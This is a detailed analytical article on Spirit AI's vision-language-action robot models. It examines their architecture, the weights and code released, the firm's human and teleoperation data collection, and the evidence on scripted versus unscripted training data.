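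Here $m$ is the average of the two routes, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the mixture $x$, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Starting from noise of 0.30, ten passes give 0.27, 0.24, 0.22, 0.21, 0.21, 0.25, 0.37, 0.58, 0.79 and 1.00. The number drifts towards the middle at first, because a mixture that is nearly all noise gives little information about the route, and then moves to the right. Starting from −0.30, it ends at −1.00 in the same way.

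Chunks also help here because the model draws noise only once for each chunk, and by the next cycle the images show the arm already on one side of the vase. If the model drew new noise at every time step, it might go left, then right, then left again.

Regression can work when demonstrators mostly agree, as they do when following a script. Kadam and Parsa describe it as the fastest option and well suited to narrow fine-tuning, usually with absolute error in place of squared error. If demonstrators split 60–40 between the two routes, the answer that minimizes absolute error is the more popular route, which is safe. With an exact 50–50 split, every answer between −1 and 1 has the same error, including the one that hits the vase.

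Spirit AI's unscripted recordings presumably contain many more disagreements of this kind, so a design that can represent several good answers fits its strategy. But the design isn't evidence that unscripted recordings produce a better robot, because Physical Intelligence used the same kind of action part in π0, which it trained on about 10,000 hours of teleoperation data, by Kadam and Parsa's count.

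### How it compares with π0.5

Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 both combine a vision-language model that others had already trained with a network that produces continuous movements. In π0.5, the vision-language model is a Google model with between 2 and 3 billion weights, and the movement network has 300 million.

The clearest difference is that π0.5 generates a short written subtask before any movement. Given the command to clean a kitchen, it may first output "pick up the plate". The part that generates movements then receives this subtask instead of the original command. Black and colleagues use the same network for both stages. As Spirit AI describes it, v1.5 generates a chunk directly from images and an instruction, without a subtask. This might matter a lot for an instruction like "tidy up the living room", but it is unlikely to matter for the box task, where the instruction is already about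 as short as a subtask.

The two models may also differ in how their parts connect. In π0 and π0.5, the movement network is part of the same transformer as the vision-language model and can draw on that model's internal numbers at every layer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower link for the model in *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used a fixed set of summary tokens because it is lighter and faster. They found that the robot could then become imprecise or hesitant, which they attributed to task reasoning leaking into the movement signal. Blocking the least relevant parts of the signal helped. Spirit AI's documentation does not specify which kind of link v1.5 uses.

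The published design doesn't look hard for rivals to copy. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, several other models have diffusion or flow-matching parts, and some of the code came from Physical Intelligence. The model's size is also ordinary, since most recent VLA models in Kadam and Parsa's survey have 3 to 7 billion weights. If v1.5 was better than its rivals in January, the most likely reason is its data or training method.

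### What Spirit AI released and what it promised

Researchers can only partly verify Spirit AI's benchmark results using what it published, although in January the company presented the release as a way to "independently verify" them.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Released in January 2026 |
| Weights fine-tuned for a task | Released for one task, moving objects into a box |
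| Code for running the model on RoboChallenge | Released in January 2026 |
| Fine-tuning code and instructions | Promised for the first quarter of 2026; still "coming" on 14 April |
| Fine-tuned weights for more tasks | Promised for the first quarter of 2026; still "coming" on 14 April |
| Training data | Not released |
| Full training recipe | Not published |

Spirit AI therefore missed its deadline by at least two weeks. In mid-April its repository had seven commits (saved sets of changes) and no packaged releases. The company may have published the missing items since then.

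The gap matters because RoboChallenge's main test has 30 tasks. An outsider with a RoboChallenge account can rerun the box task with Spirit AI's own weights, but has to fine-tune the base model for the others. A competent laboratory can do this, since the architecture is public and it can write its own training code. But if its results were worse than Spirit AI's, nobody could tell whether the base model or the laboratory's own training method caused the difference.

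Few people seem to have tried the model. At one point, Spirit AI's Hugging Face page showed 75 downloads in a month and one model fine-tuned from the base, which the company probably made itself.

There is no account of Spirit v1.5 comparable to Physical Intelligence's paper on π0.5, which is a useful standard for how much a company can disclose while keeping its data private. The paper describes about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes and names the other sources: fixed robot arms in homes, robots in laboratories, images and text from the web, and spoken instructions from human supervisors. It also reports that training ran for 280,000 steps and then another 80,000, and lists the sources used in each stage.

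### What each model learned from

The model's 4 billion weights result from training, but nobody can work out from them how many hours of training data came from robots and how many from people. The only information about that mix is what Spirit AI and others have said.

Han's 2025 account to KrASIA is the best guide to how Spirit AI trained its first model, Spirit v1. He described training on internet video, then on teleoperation data, and then with reinforcement learning, but gave no amounts.

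Spirit AI said in its January announcement that it "largely trained" **Spirit v1.5** on recordings in which operators pursued a goal without a script. The announcement doesn't describe the rest of the data, and it mentions neither human video nor wearable devices. "Operators" most naturally means people controlling robots, although it could also include people wearing sensors.

The one outside hint about Spirit v1.5's training data comes from Wang and colleagues, who list several models pre-trained on more than 10,000 hours of expert teleoperation data and include a reference to "Team, 2026". This is probably Spirit v1.5, because the citation that Spirit AI asks researchers to use gives the author as "Spirit AI Team", and reference software would normally treat "Team" as the surname. But the hint is weak, because other groups also sign themselves as teams, and Wang and colleagues had no evident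 access to Spirit AI's data.

Spirit AI's February funding announcement, which emphasized human video and wearable sensors, cited more than 200,000 hours of interaction data. That figure is the total for everything the company had collected, and the company didn't tie it to any model. Because the announcement mentioned v1.5's first place on RoboChallenge just below the figure, a reader could easily conclude that v1.5 came first because of 200,000 hours of human data, but the company did not claim this.

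This is a problem for the public case Spirit AI made in February. Going by the January announcement, v1.5 at best shows what unscripted data can do. If most of its training data came from teleoperated robots, its success is almost no evidence that recordings of people can replace robot data, which is where the big savings would come from.

The evidence for human data is better for Spirit v1.6. According to Huxiu's June report, the model's development relied on real-world data from the company's own handheld collection devices. The report doesn't give the hours of data used for v1.6 or the share that came from robots.

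### Spirit v1.6 and its world model

Spirit AI announced v1.6 on 3 June 2026. Coverage of the launch mentions no released weights or code, so v1.6 can't be inspected the way v1.5 can. Gasgoo describes a "deeply integrated" combination of a VLA model and a world model, which covers everything from perception to action planning and the prediction of future states. It contrasts this with the usual practice of joining separate modules. Huxiu adds only that the combination is meant to learn future states and actions more effectively.

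In a system of separate modules, one model might generate a picture of the table with the block already in the box, and another might work out how to get there. If the picture is wrong, the second model pursues an impossible goal. An integrated system would share its internal representation between the two jobs and train them together. One common way to do this is to add a second term to the loss:

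$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\lVert s_{t+H} - \hat{s}_{t+H} \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{action}}$ is a movement loss like the one above, $s_{t+H}$ is a numerical description of the scene after the chunk, $\hat{s}_{t+H}$ is the model's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts. This is a general form, and Spirit AI has not said whether v1.6 uses it.

The second term could be particularly valuable to a company that wants to train robots on human data. The movement loss requires a recorded movement $a$ for every example, which ordinary video lacks. Video does show what happened next, so a clip of someone knocking over a glass can train the prediction of future states even though nobody measured how the person's hand moved. Kadam and Parsa describe an earlier model, GR-2, whose developers used 38 million clips to train it to generate video before it learned any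 robot actions.

A world model could also help while the robot is working. Suppose a bottle stands near the edge of the table and the model generates two possible action chunks. If it predicts that the first will push the bottle off, the system can choose the second. This requires extra computing. Some models instead predict the future only during training, to learn better representations. The descriptions of v1.6 don't make clear whether it uses predictions only in training or also to choose actions.

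Gasgoo credits v1.6 with overcoming the industry's problem of short-term memory in its living-room demonstration. A world model alone would not explain that, because predicting what will happen next is a different ability from remembering what has already happened. A robot that forgot which drawer it had checked would still forget even if it could predict the next two seconds well. Spirit AI may also have added some form of memory to v1.6, but the coverage doesn't describe one.

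Soft materials are another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues note that models of this kind still have trouble generating accurate images of cloth and fluids, which limits their use as practice environments for tasks such as folding clothes. Spirit AI has heavily publicized folding clothes and handling flexible cables. A model that predicts compact descriptions instead of full images may have less trouble, because it does not need to reproduce every crease.

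The idea isn't unique to Spirit AI. Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that Nvidia launched Cosmos 3, a model meant to help robots think before acting, two days before the v1.6 announcement. Kadam and Parsa's survey has a whole section on models that predict both future observations and actions.

Spirit AI could test what the world model contributes by training v1.6 twice on the same data, once with the prediction of future states and once without, and comparing the success rates. The launch coverage does not mention this kind of test, called an ablation. Spirit AI changed the architecture between v1.5 and v1.6, and quite possibly the mix of data too, so even a clear improvement between versions would not show which change caused it.

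## How the training data are collected

Spirit AI has not published the mix of data behind v1.5 or v1.6, but its staff have described the sources in general terms. They call the arrangement a "data pyramid", with cheap, plentiful data at the bottom and scarce, expensive data at the top. Guo Junliang, who leads the company's pre-training, explained the layers at a panel that Huxiu hosted in August 2026. The bottom layer is internet video of people. The middle layer is demonstrations that people record without a robot, using handheld grippers or similar devices. The top layer is data from robots, including recordings from working robots that are used for reinforcement learning.

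According to China Money Network (2026), Han's version has slightly different layers: internet video, real-world interaction data and reinforcement learning data. Neither version has a simulation layer. At the same panel, Peng Pai, a co-founder of the street-cleaning robot company 酷哇科技, put simulation in the middle of his own pyramid.

### Internet video

An online video of someone peeling a carrot doesn't record the force of the grip, the angles of the person's joints or the path of the peeler in three dimensions, so somebody has to estimate the movements before a model can learn them.

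*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual workarounds for the lack of robot movements in human video. Some researchers run a hand-pose detector, which estimates the hand's position in each frame, and convert those positions into robot hand movements. Others combine the human video with recordings from teleoperated robots, where the movements are known, and train a model to predict the missing ones. A developer can also skip the movements and use video only to teach the model what scenes look like. Gao said in February that Spirit AI pre-trains on internet video but avoids predicting every frame, which he considers a waste of computing power. Zhang and Xing, who quoted him, did not report what the model predicts instead.

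Movements estimated from video can be badly wrong, partly because a single ordinary camera cannot distinguish a small, close object from a large, distant one. A hand that moves 10 centimetres at half a metre from the lens makes the same picture as a hand twice as big that moves 20 centimetres at one metre. Guo acknowledged that human video also lacks information about contact between a robot's gripper and an object, and that its view differs from the robot's.

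Egocentric video, from a camera on the wearer's head or chest, shows a task from close to the wearer's viewpoint but still doesn't record force. Demand for it grew quickly anyway. Lian He, a vice-president of the data supplier Lightwheel (光轮智能), told the panel that customers mostly bought simulated and teleoperated data in 2025 and wanted far more egocentric video in 2026.

### From a hand movement to a robot movement

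Handheld and wearable devices measure movement as it happens, so less has to be guessed. Spirit AI has not published its own device's design. The best-documented example is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute released with open designs in 2024. Guo uses the name UMI for the whole middle layer of the pyramid.

UMI is a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera, which is its only sensor. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories $298. A demonstrator holds one in each hand, or just one, and does the task. The recording then becomes a robot movement in five steps:

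1. Before the demonstrations, the person films the scene so that software can build a map of it. The software later compares each frame with the map to work out where the gripper was and which way it pointed. Motion sensors in the camera supply the true scale and keep the tracking going through short stretches of blur.
2. Printed markers on the fingers let the software measure how far the gripper was open. The fingers are soft, so closing them further on the same object means squeezing it harder. This gives a rough, indirect record of force.
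3. The software discards demonstrations that a particular robot arm couldn't follow, for example because they go beyond its reach.
4. Each movement in the training data is expressed relative to the gripper's position at the start of the chunk, which removes any dependence on the room.
5. When the robot runs the trained model, the program corrects for delays in the camera, the computer and the arm.

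Step 4 is a short calculation. If $T(t)$ is the gripper's position and orientation on the map at time $t$, and the chunk starts at $t_0$, the training data contain

$$T_{\text{rel}}(t) = T(t_0)^{-1}\,T(t)$$

Suppose the gripper is level, points away from the door, and is 2.00 metres from the door and 0.90 metres above the floor. Half a second later, it is 2.10 metres from the door and 0.80 metres above the floor. The relative movement is 10 centimetres forward and 10 centimetres down. A robot in another building can make the same movement from wherever its own gripper is. Its control software works out the robot's joint angles, so the person's joint angles are not needed.

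Chi and colleagues had a robot put an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle to the left. The robot succeeded in all 20 attempts when it used relative movements, but in only 5 of 20 when it used positions measured from its own base, probably because of small errors in aligning the two coordinate systems.

To illustrate the timing correction in step 5, suppose an image is 0.1 seconds old when it reaches the model, the model takes 0.1 seconds to run, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to respond. The first 0.3 seconds of the predicted movement are already out of date, so the program discards them and sends the later commands early. Switching the correction off hardly affected grasping, but it cut a robot's success at tossing objects into the right bin from 105 of 120 to 69.

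The researchers checked UMI's tracking against a motion-capture system and found an average error of 6.1 millimetres and 3.5 degrees. That is accurate enough for handling a cup, but probably not for inserting a tight plug unless the robot uses its camera images to correct itself. On the cup task, UMI was more than three times as fast as teleoperation with a 3D mouse and about half as fast as a bare hand. Three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds per demonstration. A robot trained on them succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two new places, so human recordings can train a robot for at least one short task.

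A two-fingered gripper can't record what five fingers do, which matters for Spirit AI because its Moz2 robot has three-fingered hands. It also doesn't record touch. Later devices try to fill these gaps. *RUMI* (2026), a paper on a UMI variant with haptic feedback, cites several, including TacUMI for touch and DexUMI for the human hand. Guo thinks the shortage of reliable touch sensors is a bigger obstacle than getting models to use their readings. Lian pointed out that a hand inside a sensor glove doesn't feel what a bare hand feels.

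Spirit AI's own device was in its fifth generation by February 2026, according to Zhang and Xing. Guo described the equipment in this layer as handheld grippers built much like the end of a robot's arm. The company has given no tracking error for its device, which would be the most useful number for judging the recordings.

### Teleoperation and the robot's own practice

Teleoperation equipment records the robot's joint angles directly, so its movements do not have to be estimated. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes this process at a large Beijing centre. Force and touch are often missing from these data too. Zheng Yujing, a co-founder of the data-infrastructure firm 刻行时空, told the Huxiu panel that an operator would need to feel the contact through the controls, and that nobody yet makes a standard device for this that others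 can copy at scale.

The operators are also slower than people who actually do the job. Zhang Yufeng, chief executive of the robotics company 无界动力, told Yicai in September 2026 that operators don't face the production pressure of a factory or shop, and that mock-up rooms lack the randomness of real ones.

Operators' habits also carry over to the model. In 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews from October 2026, an operator at another company, 灵御智能, described sometimes closing the gripper on nothing without noticing. The operator said the resulting model's gripper twitched in the same way. This is only an anecdote, but one would expect imitation learning to copy this kind of error from untidy data.

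In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task itself, and an algorithm makes the movements from its better attempts more likely. The robot's own commands serve as the action labels, but a person or a program has to score each attempt as a success or failure. The robot must also be fairly competent already, or it will break things and record mostly failures.

Spirit AI has few working robots, but thirty of them, working 16 hours a day for 300 days, would record 144,000 hours of data, not far below the company's total in February. Most of the data would show the same few movements, though, and Guo said that extra recordings of an action add almost nothing once there are enough of them.

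### How much Spirit AI has collected

All the available figures come from the company or from reporters who interviewed its staff.

| Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 hours of data | February 2026 | Spirit AI |
| Target of more than 1 million hours by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | Spirit AI |
| Cost 90% below that of teleoperation | February 2026 | Spirit AI |
| Data team of about 1,000 people | April 2026 | Caixin, in a reprint by Global Neighbours |
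| Collection in more than 100 cities | June 2026 | China Money Network |
| About 1,000 contractors | September 2026 | Reuters, carried by AsiaOne |

Spirit AI called the 200,000 hours "interaction data" in its English press release, which suggests that they came from people or robots wearing the company's sensors. A day earlier, Zhang and Xing had used a similar phrase but said that the total included internet video. This makes a big difference because a company can download video almost without limit. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, or some 307 million hours. Without a breakdown by source, readers can learn little from the total about how much data Spirit AI has collected itself.

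It is also unclear whether the company counts hours before or after quality checks. The manager of another organisation's data centre in Beijing told Yicai that a collector there records about six hours a day, of which three or four pass. If Spirit AI's 200,000 hours are raw recordings and a similar share is rejected, between 100,000 and 133,000 hours would remain.

To reach the target, Spirit AI needed another 800,000 hours between late February and the end of December. For 1,000 contractors, that is 800 hours each, or about 18 hours a week for 44 weeks. A contractor working six days a week would need to collect three usable hours a day. Collectors elsewhere manage three to four, so the target was feasible if nearly all the contractors worked full time from the start. If many are part-time or joined in April, Spirit AI would need internet video or other sources to make up the difference.

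Spirit AI does not appear to have published a later count. Han gave no total in his interview with 金融界 on 7 November, with less than two months to go, although he said the leading companies had all begun collecting data on a large scale. At least one rival had already passed the mark. Maniformer (2026), a data company that belongs to AgiBot, announced on 31 August that it had more than 1 million hours of human data and had delivered 20,000 collection devices.

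The 90% saving is plausible, but nobody outside Spirit AI can check it. It could be a saving per demonstration or per recorded hour. If Spirit AI's device, like UMI, is three times as fast as teleoperation, the labour cost per demonstration falls by two-thirds. The total cost per demonstration then falls by 90% only if labour was at most 30% of the cost of teleoperation and the other costs, mainly the robot, disappear. The labour cost per recorded hour doesn't change, so for a 90% saving per hour, the robot would have to account for nearly all of the original cost.

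### A million hours and the "100,000-year data gap"

One million hours is about 114 years of continuous recording, far less than the data used to train a large vision-language model. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train such a model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of contained about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much data as ChatGPT.

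In hours, Goldberg's figure is about 877 million, so Spirit AI would cover roughly 0.1% of it by meeting its target.

He considered three ways to go faster. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he argued that teleoperation is too slow, simulation is unreliable for handling objects, and precise 3D motion is extremely hard to recover from internet video. He prefers to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data this way from robots that sort packages. That is about 193,000 hours, nearly the same as Spirit AI's February total, but from a much narrower range of work.

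His list omits handheld and wearable devices, the data source Spirit AI is betting on most heavily. These devices track movement in three dimensions, which avoids much of his objection to video, and they don't need a robot.

The 100,000-year forecast also assumes that collection never speeds up, but it already has. Huang Darong, who runs a data start-up, told DoNews in September 2026 that two Chinese suppliers could each collect a million hours a month. At that rate, the two would need about 37 years to collect 877 million hours, and twenty such suppliers would need less than four. Huang added that few Chinese companies were buying first-person video on that scale because they couldn't afford it. Money may therefore limit collection more than time does.

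Others reject the comparison with language models. In *VLA与WAM并非对立 数据质量决定智能的天花板* (2026), Galaxea's founder Gao Jiyang estimated that a person spends about 120,000 waking hours interacting with the physical world before turning 18. By that estimate, a million hours equals the experience of 8.3 people, and he expects a breakthrough between 1 million and 10 million hours. This comparison is more encouraging, but a child learns with its own body and can feel what it touches. A robot model learns from recordings of other bodies, mostly without touch, so it may need far more data. Gao also has an incentive to favor the million-hour figure, because Galaxea is collecting that amount.

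Peng told the Huxiu panel that many of these totals come from converting the word counts of language models into hours, and that at present nobody can confirm or refute them. He cares more about what an hour contains, because a sweeping robot may learn far more from one plastic bag outside a market than from 100 kilometres of empty road. Zheng gave a range of at least 100,000 to 1 million hours for models that handle objects.

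Goldberg's figure is a poor forecast, but it is useful for showing that a million hours of data, however enormous it sounds, is small by the standards of the language models to which robotics companies like to compare themselves.

### Repetition at the data centre

Spirit AI praises unscripted data, but on 17 September 2026 Reuters saw repeated motions at the company's Beijing data centre, including kitchen tasks and unlocking safes.

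The two are less contradictory than they seem, because a person can repeat a task without repeating the movement. One collector interviewed by 钛媒体, who worked for another company in Shanxi, had to fold T-shirts, skirts and coats in different rooms, varying the method and angle each time. The Beijing centre is also only part of the operation. Reuters' *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* (2026) reported that the contractors wear the equipment in households and on production lines, where real work should supply more variety.

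A harder problem is recording real mistakes. In a February interview with Caixin, Gao said he had told collectors to behave casually, for example by accidentally knocking over a cup and picking it up again. But a collector who does this on instruction knows the cup is about to fall and is probably ready to react. The recording may still teach a robot to pick up a fallen cup, but it is less likely to show how someone reacts to a surprise.

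Quality control can have the same effect. At the Shanxi company, reviewers rejected clips with irregular movements, and the collector had to reach 85% accuracy. Spirit AI could be keeping such clips on purpose, but it has not published its rules for accepting recordings. Those rules would be better evidence than a short visit of whether its data are "dirty". Controlled experiments are needed to tell whether dirty data train a better model.

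### Pay, strain and filming at home

The people 钛媒体 interviewed worked for other companies, so their pay and conditions are only a guide to Spirit AI's. The Shanxi collector, aged 22, worked six days a week and earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift or 135 for a night shift. He wore a headset and a battery backpack and held a gripper in each hand. Thin clothes kept slipping out of the grippers, and he had to start again when they did. His shoulders, wrists and neck ached, and he left after a month. A 23-year-old in Guangzhou earned 100 yuan a day, then 150 after moving to parcel labelling, and never saw a robot at work in several months.

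A collector in Chongqing does housework at home with a camera on her head. She makes about 5,000 yuan a month, with social insurance, and likes the flexible hours. Making a bed takes about three minutes, and she has to record it 50 times. The camera weighs around 250 grams and makes her dizzy after a while, but she preferred it to an earlier job where she held a gripper weighing 500 to 600 grams in each hand. The UMI gripper weighs 780 grams. Part-time work like hers pays about 20 yuan an hour, and some apps start at 12 yuan.

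Wages at these rates are a small expense for a company with Spirit AI's funding. At 120 yuan for three usable hours, basic pay for 800,000 hours would be 32 million yuan, while Han planned to spend about 500 million yuan of the June money on data. Equipment, checking and management cost extra, and mistakes can be expensive. A team leader in Jiangsu told 钛媒体 that one wrong setting had ruined several hundred hours of recordings.

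Working conditions elsewhere in the industry have drawn criticism. An investigation by the magazine Rest of World, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), described hundreds of young workers at a Shanghai start-up spending their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. In India, factory workers who wear body cameras fear surveillance and losing their jobs, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

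Filming in homes adds a privacy problem. Reviewers at the Chongqing company check that the wearer does not appear in the footage, but they still see the inside of the home, and the camera may also record a child, a visitor or a bank letter on the table.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires consent for this kind of recording unless another legal ground applies. It requires separate consent for sensitive information, which includes biometric data and anything about a child under 14, whose parents must agree. The Civil Code also bars people from filming inside someone else's home without clear permission. A contractor's signature therefore doesn't cover a flatmate. People can also withdraw consent. A company can then delete the video, but it can't easily remove the video's influence from a model already trained on it. The public accounts of Spirit AI's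 home collection don't cover how the company handles these issues.

### Why not simulate it?

Generating the data in a simulator would avoid the sore necks and the cameras in kitchens. Gao's objection is that simulators handle soft objects poorly, and he gave Reuters the example of electric cables. Han told 金融界 that simulators also don't accurately reproduce how hard to push or how to recover when something slips. Spirit AI probably still uses some simulation, since its February press release describes models that "bridge simulation and reality".

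Goldberg is generally sceptical of data-hungry robotics, but he agrees with them on this point. He wrote that simulation works well for drones, walking and even backflips. But handling objects depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. In DoNews, Huang compared robotics to the early years of self-driving cars, when companies needed a lot of real driving data before synthetic data became useful for rare events.

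Developers who use simulators point out that a simulator records every joint angle, contact and force, which human video leaves out, because the computer calculates them. It can also generate failures cheaply and safely. Lian, whose company Lightwheel sells simulated data, gave the example of a nuclear power station, where operators can't stop the equipment so that a robot can practise. He expects developers to keep mixing simulation with first-person video and data from handheld devices, because each has gaps.

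Simulation is also attractive because it can produce data quickly. 雷峰网's *全行业两年攒下百万小时数据，影溯想 1 个月生产完* reported in October 2026 that 影溯, a company in Hangzhou, wants to produce a million hours of simulated data in a month. At ordinary speed, that would take about 1,400 virtual robots running day and night, which requires buying computing power instead of hiring people.

Gao's preference for real data is easy to defend for Spirit AI's cable work at CATL, but harder to defend for plates, boxes and fridge doors. These are rigid objects, which he agrees simulators handle well. Spirit AI may be paying people to record some movements that a computer could generate for less.

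## Controlled experiments on unscripted and scripted data

Researchers can test Spirit AI's preference for unscripted recordings by training one model on scripted data and an otherwise identical one on unscripted data, teaching both the same new tasks, and counting how often a robot succeeds with each. The company has published a partial version of this test.

### Spirit AI's own comparison

When it released v1.5 in January 2026, Spirit AI reported that it had pre-trained one model on scripted demonstrations and another on varied, unscripted sessions, with the same data budget for each. It then fine-tuned both on tasks new to both models. The model pre-trained on unscripted data needed significantly less time to learn these tasks. It also had a lower validation error, meaning it predicted the movements in recordings kept out of training more accurately. Spirit AI titled its blog post about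 v1.5 "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models".

That title is much stronger than the evidence in the January release. The release doesn't give the size of either difference, the hours of data, the number of new tasks, or the number of times the company trained each model, which matters because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. "The same data budget" is also ambiguous, since it could mean equal hours, equal numbers of recordings or equal cost. An hour of unscripted work probably contains more movement than an hour of scripted takes, because nobody has to reset the objects between takes. No other laboratory can repeat the comparison exactly, because Spirit AI has not released its training data.

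The most important omission is the success rate on robots. A model with a lower validation error can still control a robot worse, as Gao's own research group at Tsinghua found. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), the group fine-tuned the vision part of a water-pouring model in two ways. The version with the lower validation error (0.0049 against 0.0060) scored 0.72 out of 1 on a real robot, while the other scored 0.90. The group decided that validation error was not fully reliable and used it mostly to catch models with obvious problems. *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), OpenDriveLab's account of building another robot model, also warns that accurate predictions are only part of what makes a robot succeed.

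Spirit AI's result is still weak evidence in the company's favor. In one of the Tsinghua group's other experiments, robots scored higher when validation error was lower, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two. A lower error is therefore a reason to expect a robot to perform better, but the robot still needs to be tested.

### What "dirty" can mean

The two sets of recordings also differed in several ways at once, so if the unscripted model really was better, the reason could be the range of skills, the recoveries or the varied surroundings. Gao has said that "dirty data is the key to scaling VLA models", according to a February release from Spirit AI, but at least three separate things can make data dirty:

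- **Variety of scenes:** different rooms, lighting, backgrounds and objects.
- **Variety of motions:** different tasks, and different orders, routes and speeds for the same task.
- **Errors:** dropped objects, failed grasps, pauses, and faults in the recording itself, such as lost tracking.

A collector who folds a shirt the same way in a hundred flats varies only the scene, while ten people who each fold it their own way on one table vary only the motions. The difference matters to a company spending money on data, because it would get more varied scenes by sending collectors to more homes, more varied motions by giving them looser instructions, and more errors by rejecting fewer recordings.

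Rocking Robots' *Spirit AI Lands $280M to Scale Robots Through Dirty Data* describes the company's data as both unscripted and less heavily curated. The research treats these two properties very differently.

### Different rooms and different objects

The evidence is strongest for variety of scenes. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the closest thing to a scientific origin for Spirit AI's strategy, tested this variety. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld UMI grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. They concentrated on two tasks. In one, the robot tips a bottle over a mug and then puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. They trained separate models for each task, so the study doesn't show how a general-purpose model learns new tasks.

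For one experiment, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using the same objects throughout. They trained 21 models on different portions of these recordings and tested each model five times in each of eight environments that weren't in its training data. A tester scored each step of the task out of 3. The models were run in a shuffled order, so the tester didn't know which one was controlling the robot.

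The results roughly followed a power law:

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the number of training environments and $Y$ is the error, which is 1 minus the robot's score as a fraction of the maximum. The constant $\beta$ is the error that the formula gives for a single environment, and $\alpha$ is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Doubling the number of environments multiplies the error by

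$$\frac{\beta(2X)^{\alpha}}{\beta X^{\alpha}} = 2^{\alpha}$$

regardless of the starting number.

For the mouse task, fitting the formula to the published scores gives $\beta \approx 0.83$ and $\alpha \approx -0.47$. With 16 environments, the error is 0.83 × 16^−0.47, or about 0.23, and with 32 it is about 0.16. Each doubling of the number of environments cuts the error by about 28%. For the pouring task, $\alpha$ is about −0.84, so each doubling cuts the error by about 44%.

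Each of these fits is rough and uses only six points. The formula for pouring gives an error of 1.18 with one environment, although the error can't be above 1. The researchers also predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task in new places and with new objects would take 1,191 combinations of environment and object, 37 times as many as they had tried. This prediction assumes that the error keeps falling towards zero. If the small tracking errors of handheld grippers keep the error above some minimum, six points would be too few to show it.

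More environments usually mean more recordings, so the improvement might come from quantity alone. This table checks that possibility by comparing the study's raw scores for models that all learned the pouring task from about 200 demonstrations in total.

| Training environments | Demonstrations in each, approximately | Score in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 54 | 0.48 |
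| 8 | 27 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 7 | 0.73 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more places nearly doubled the score, with most of the gain coming by the eighth environment.

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In an experiment with 16 environments and four sets of objects in each, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 800, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The researchers therefore recommended recording about 50 demonstrations with one set of objects and then moving to a new place. They tried this on two new tasks, with four people collecting all the data in an afternoon. In places it had never seen, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts to fold a towel and 90% of attempts to unplug a charger.

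If the rule holds for housework, the collector in Chongqing who had to make the same bed 50 times was close to the point where switching to a different bed would have been more useful. But the researchers expected harder tasks to need more repetition, and making a bed is much harder than the mouse pad task, so that point may come later for beds.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Spirit AI's rival AgiBot, have since tested variety with a general-purpose model. They used more than a million demonstrations that AgiBot, a robot maker, had recorded on one type of robot. They pre-trained a model on each of three subsets, each a tenth of the total, and then fine-tuned all three models in the same way on four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

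The model trained on only a tenth of the scenes scored 0.33 out of 1, and the one trained on only the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests scored 0.36. A model trained on a random tenth of all the data scored 0.46, even though only 59% of its recordings involved the skills that the tests required, compared with 71% for the set chosen for relevance. When the researchers changed the objects and surroundings, the model trained on the random sample scored 0.13 higher than the model with few scenes and 0.08 higher than the model with few tasks.

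This is a better test than Spirit AI's, because it has equal amounts of data, published scores and 120 robot trials per model. It supports the company's claim that variety helps a model learn new tasks. However, AgiBot collected all of this data under a standardized protocol with strict checks. The experiment compares more varied clean data with less varied clean data, so it doesn't show that "clean data is the enemy".

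### More hours

Spirit AI also says that v1.5 keeps improving on new tasks as the volume of varied data grows, but it gave no figures in the January release. Other companies have published tests of data volume, but the results provide less evidence about variety than the titles or introductions suggest.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, increased LingBot-VLA's pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation. The success rate on 25 tasks rose steadily and showed no sign of levelling off, with broadly similar trends on three types of robot. The introduction presents this as a study of both volume and diversity, but the experiment deliberately varied only the hours. The larger datasets probably also covered more tasks and objects, in which case the results don't separate the effect of volume from that of diversity.

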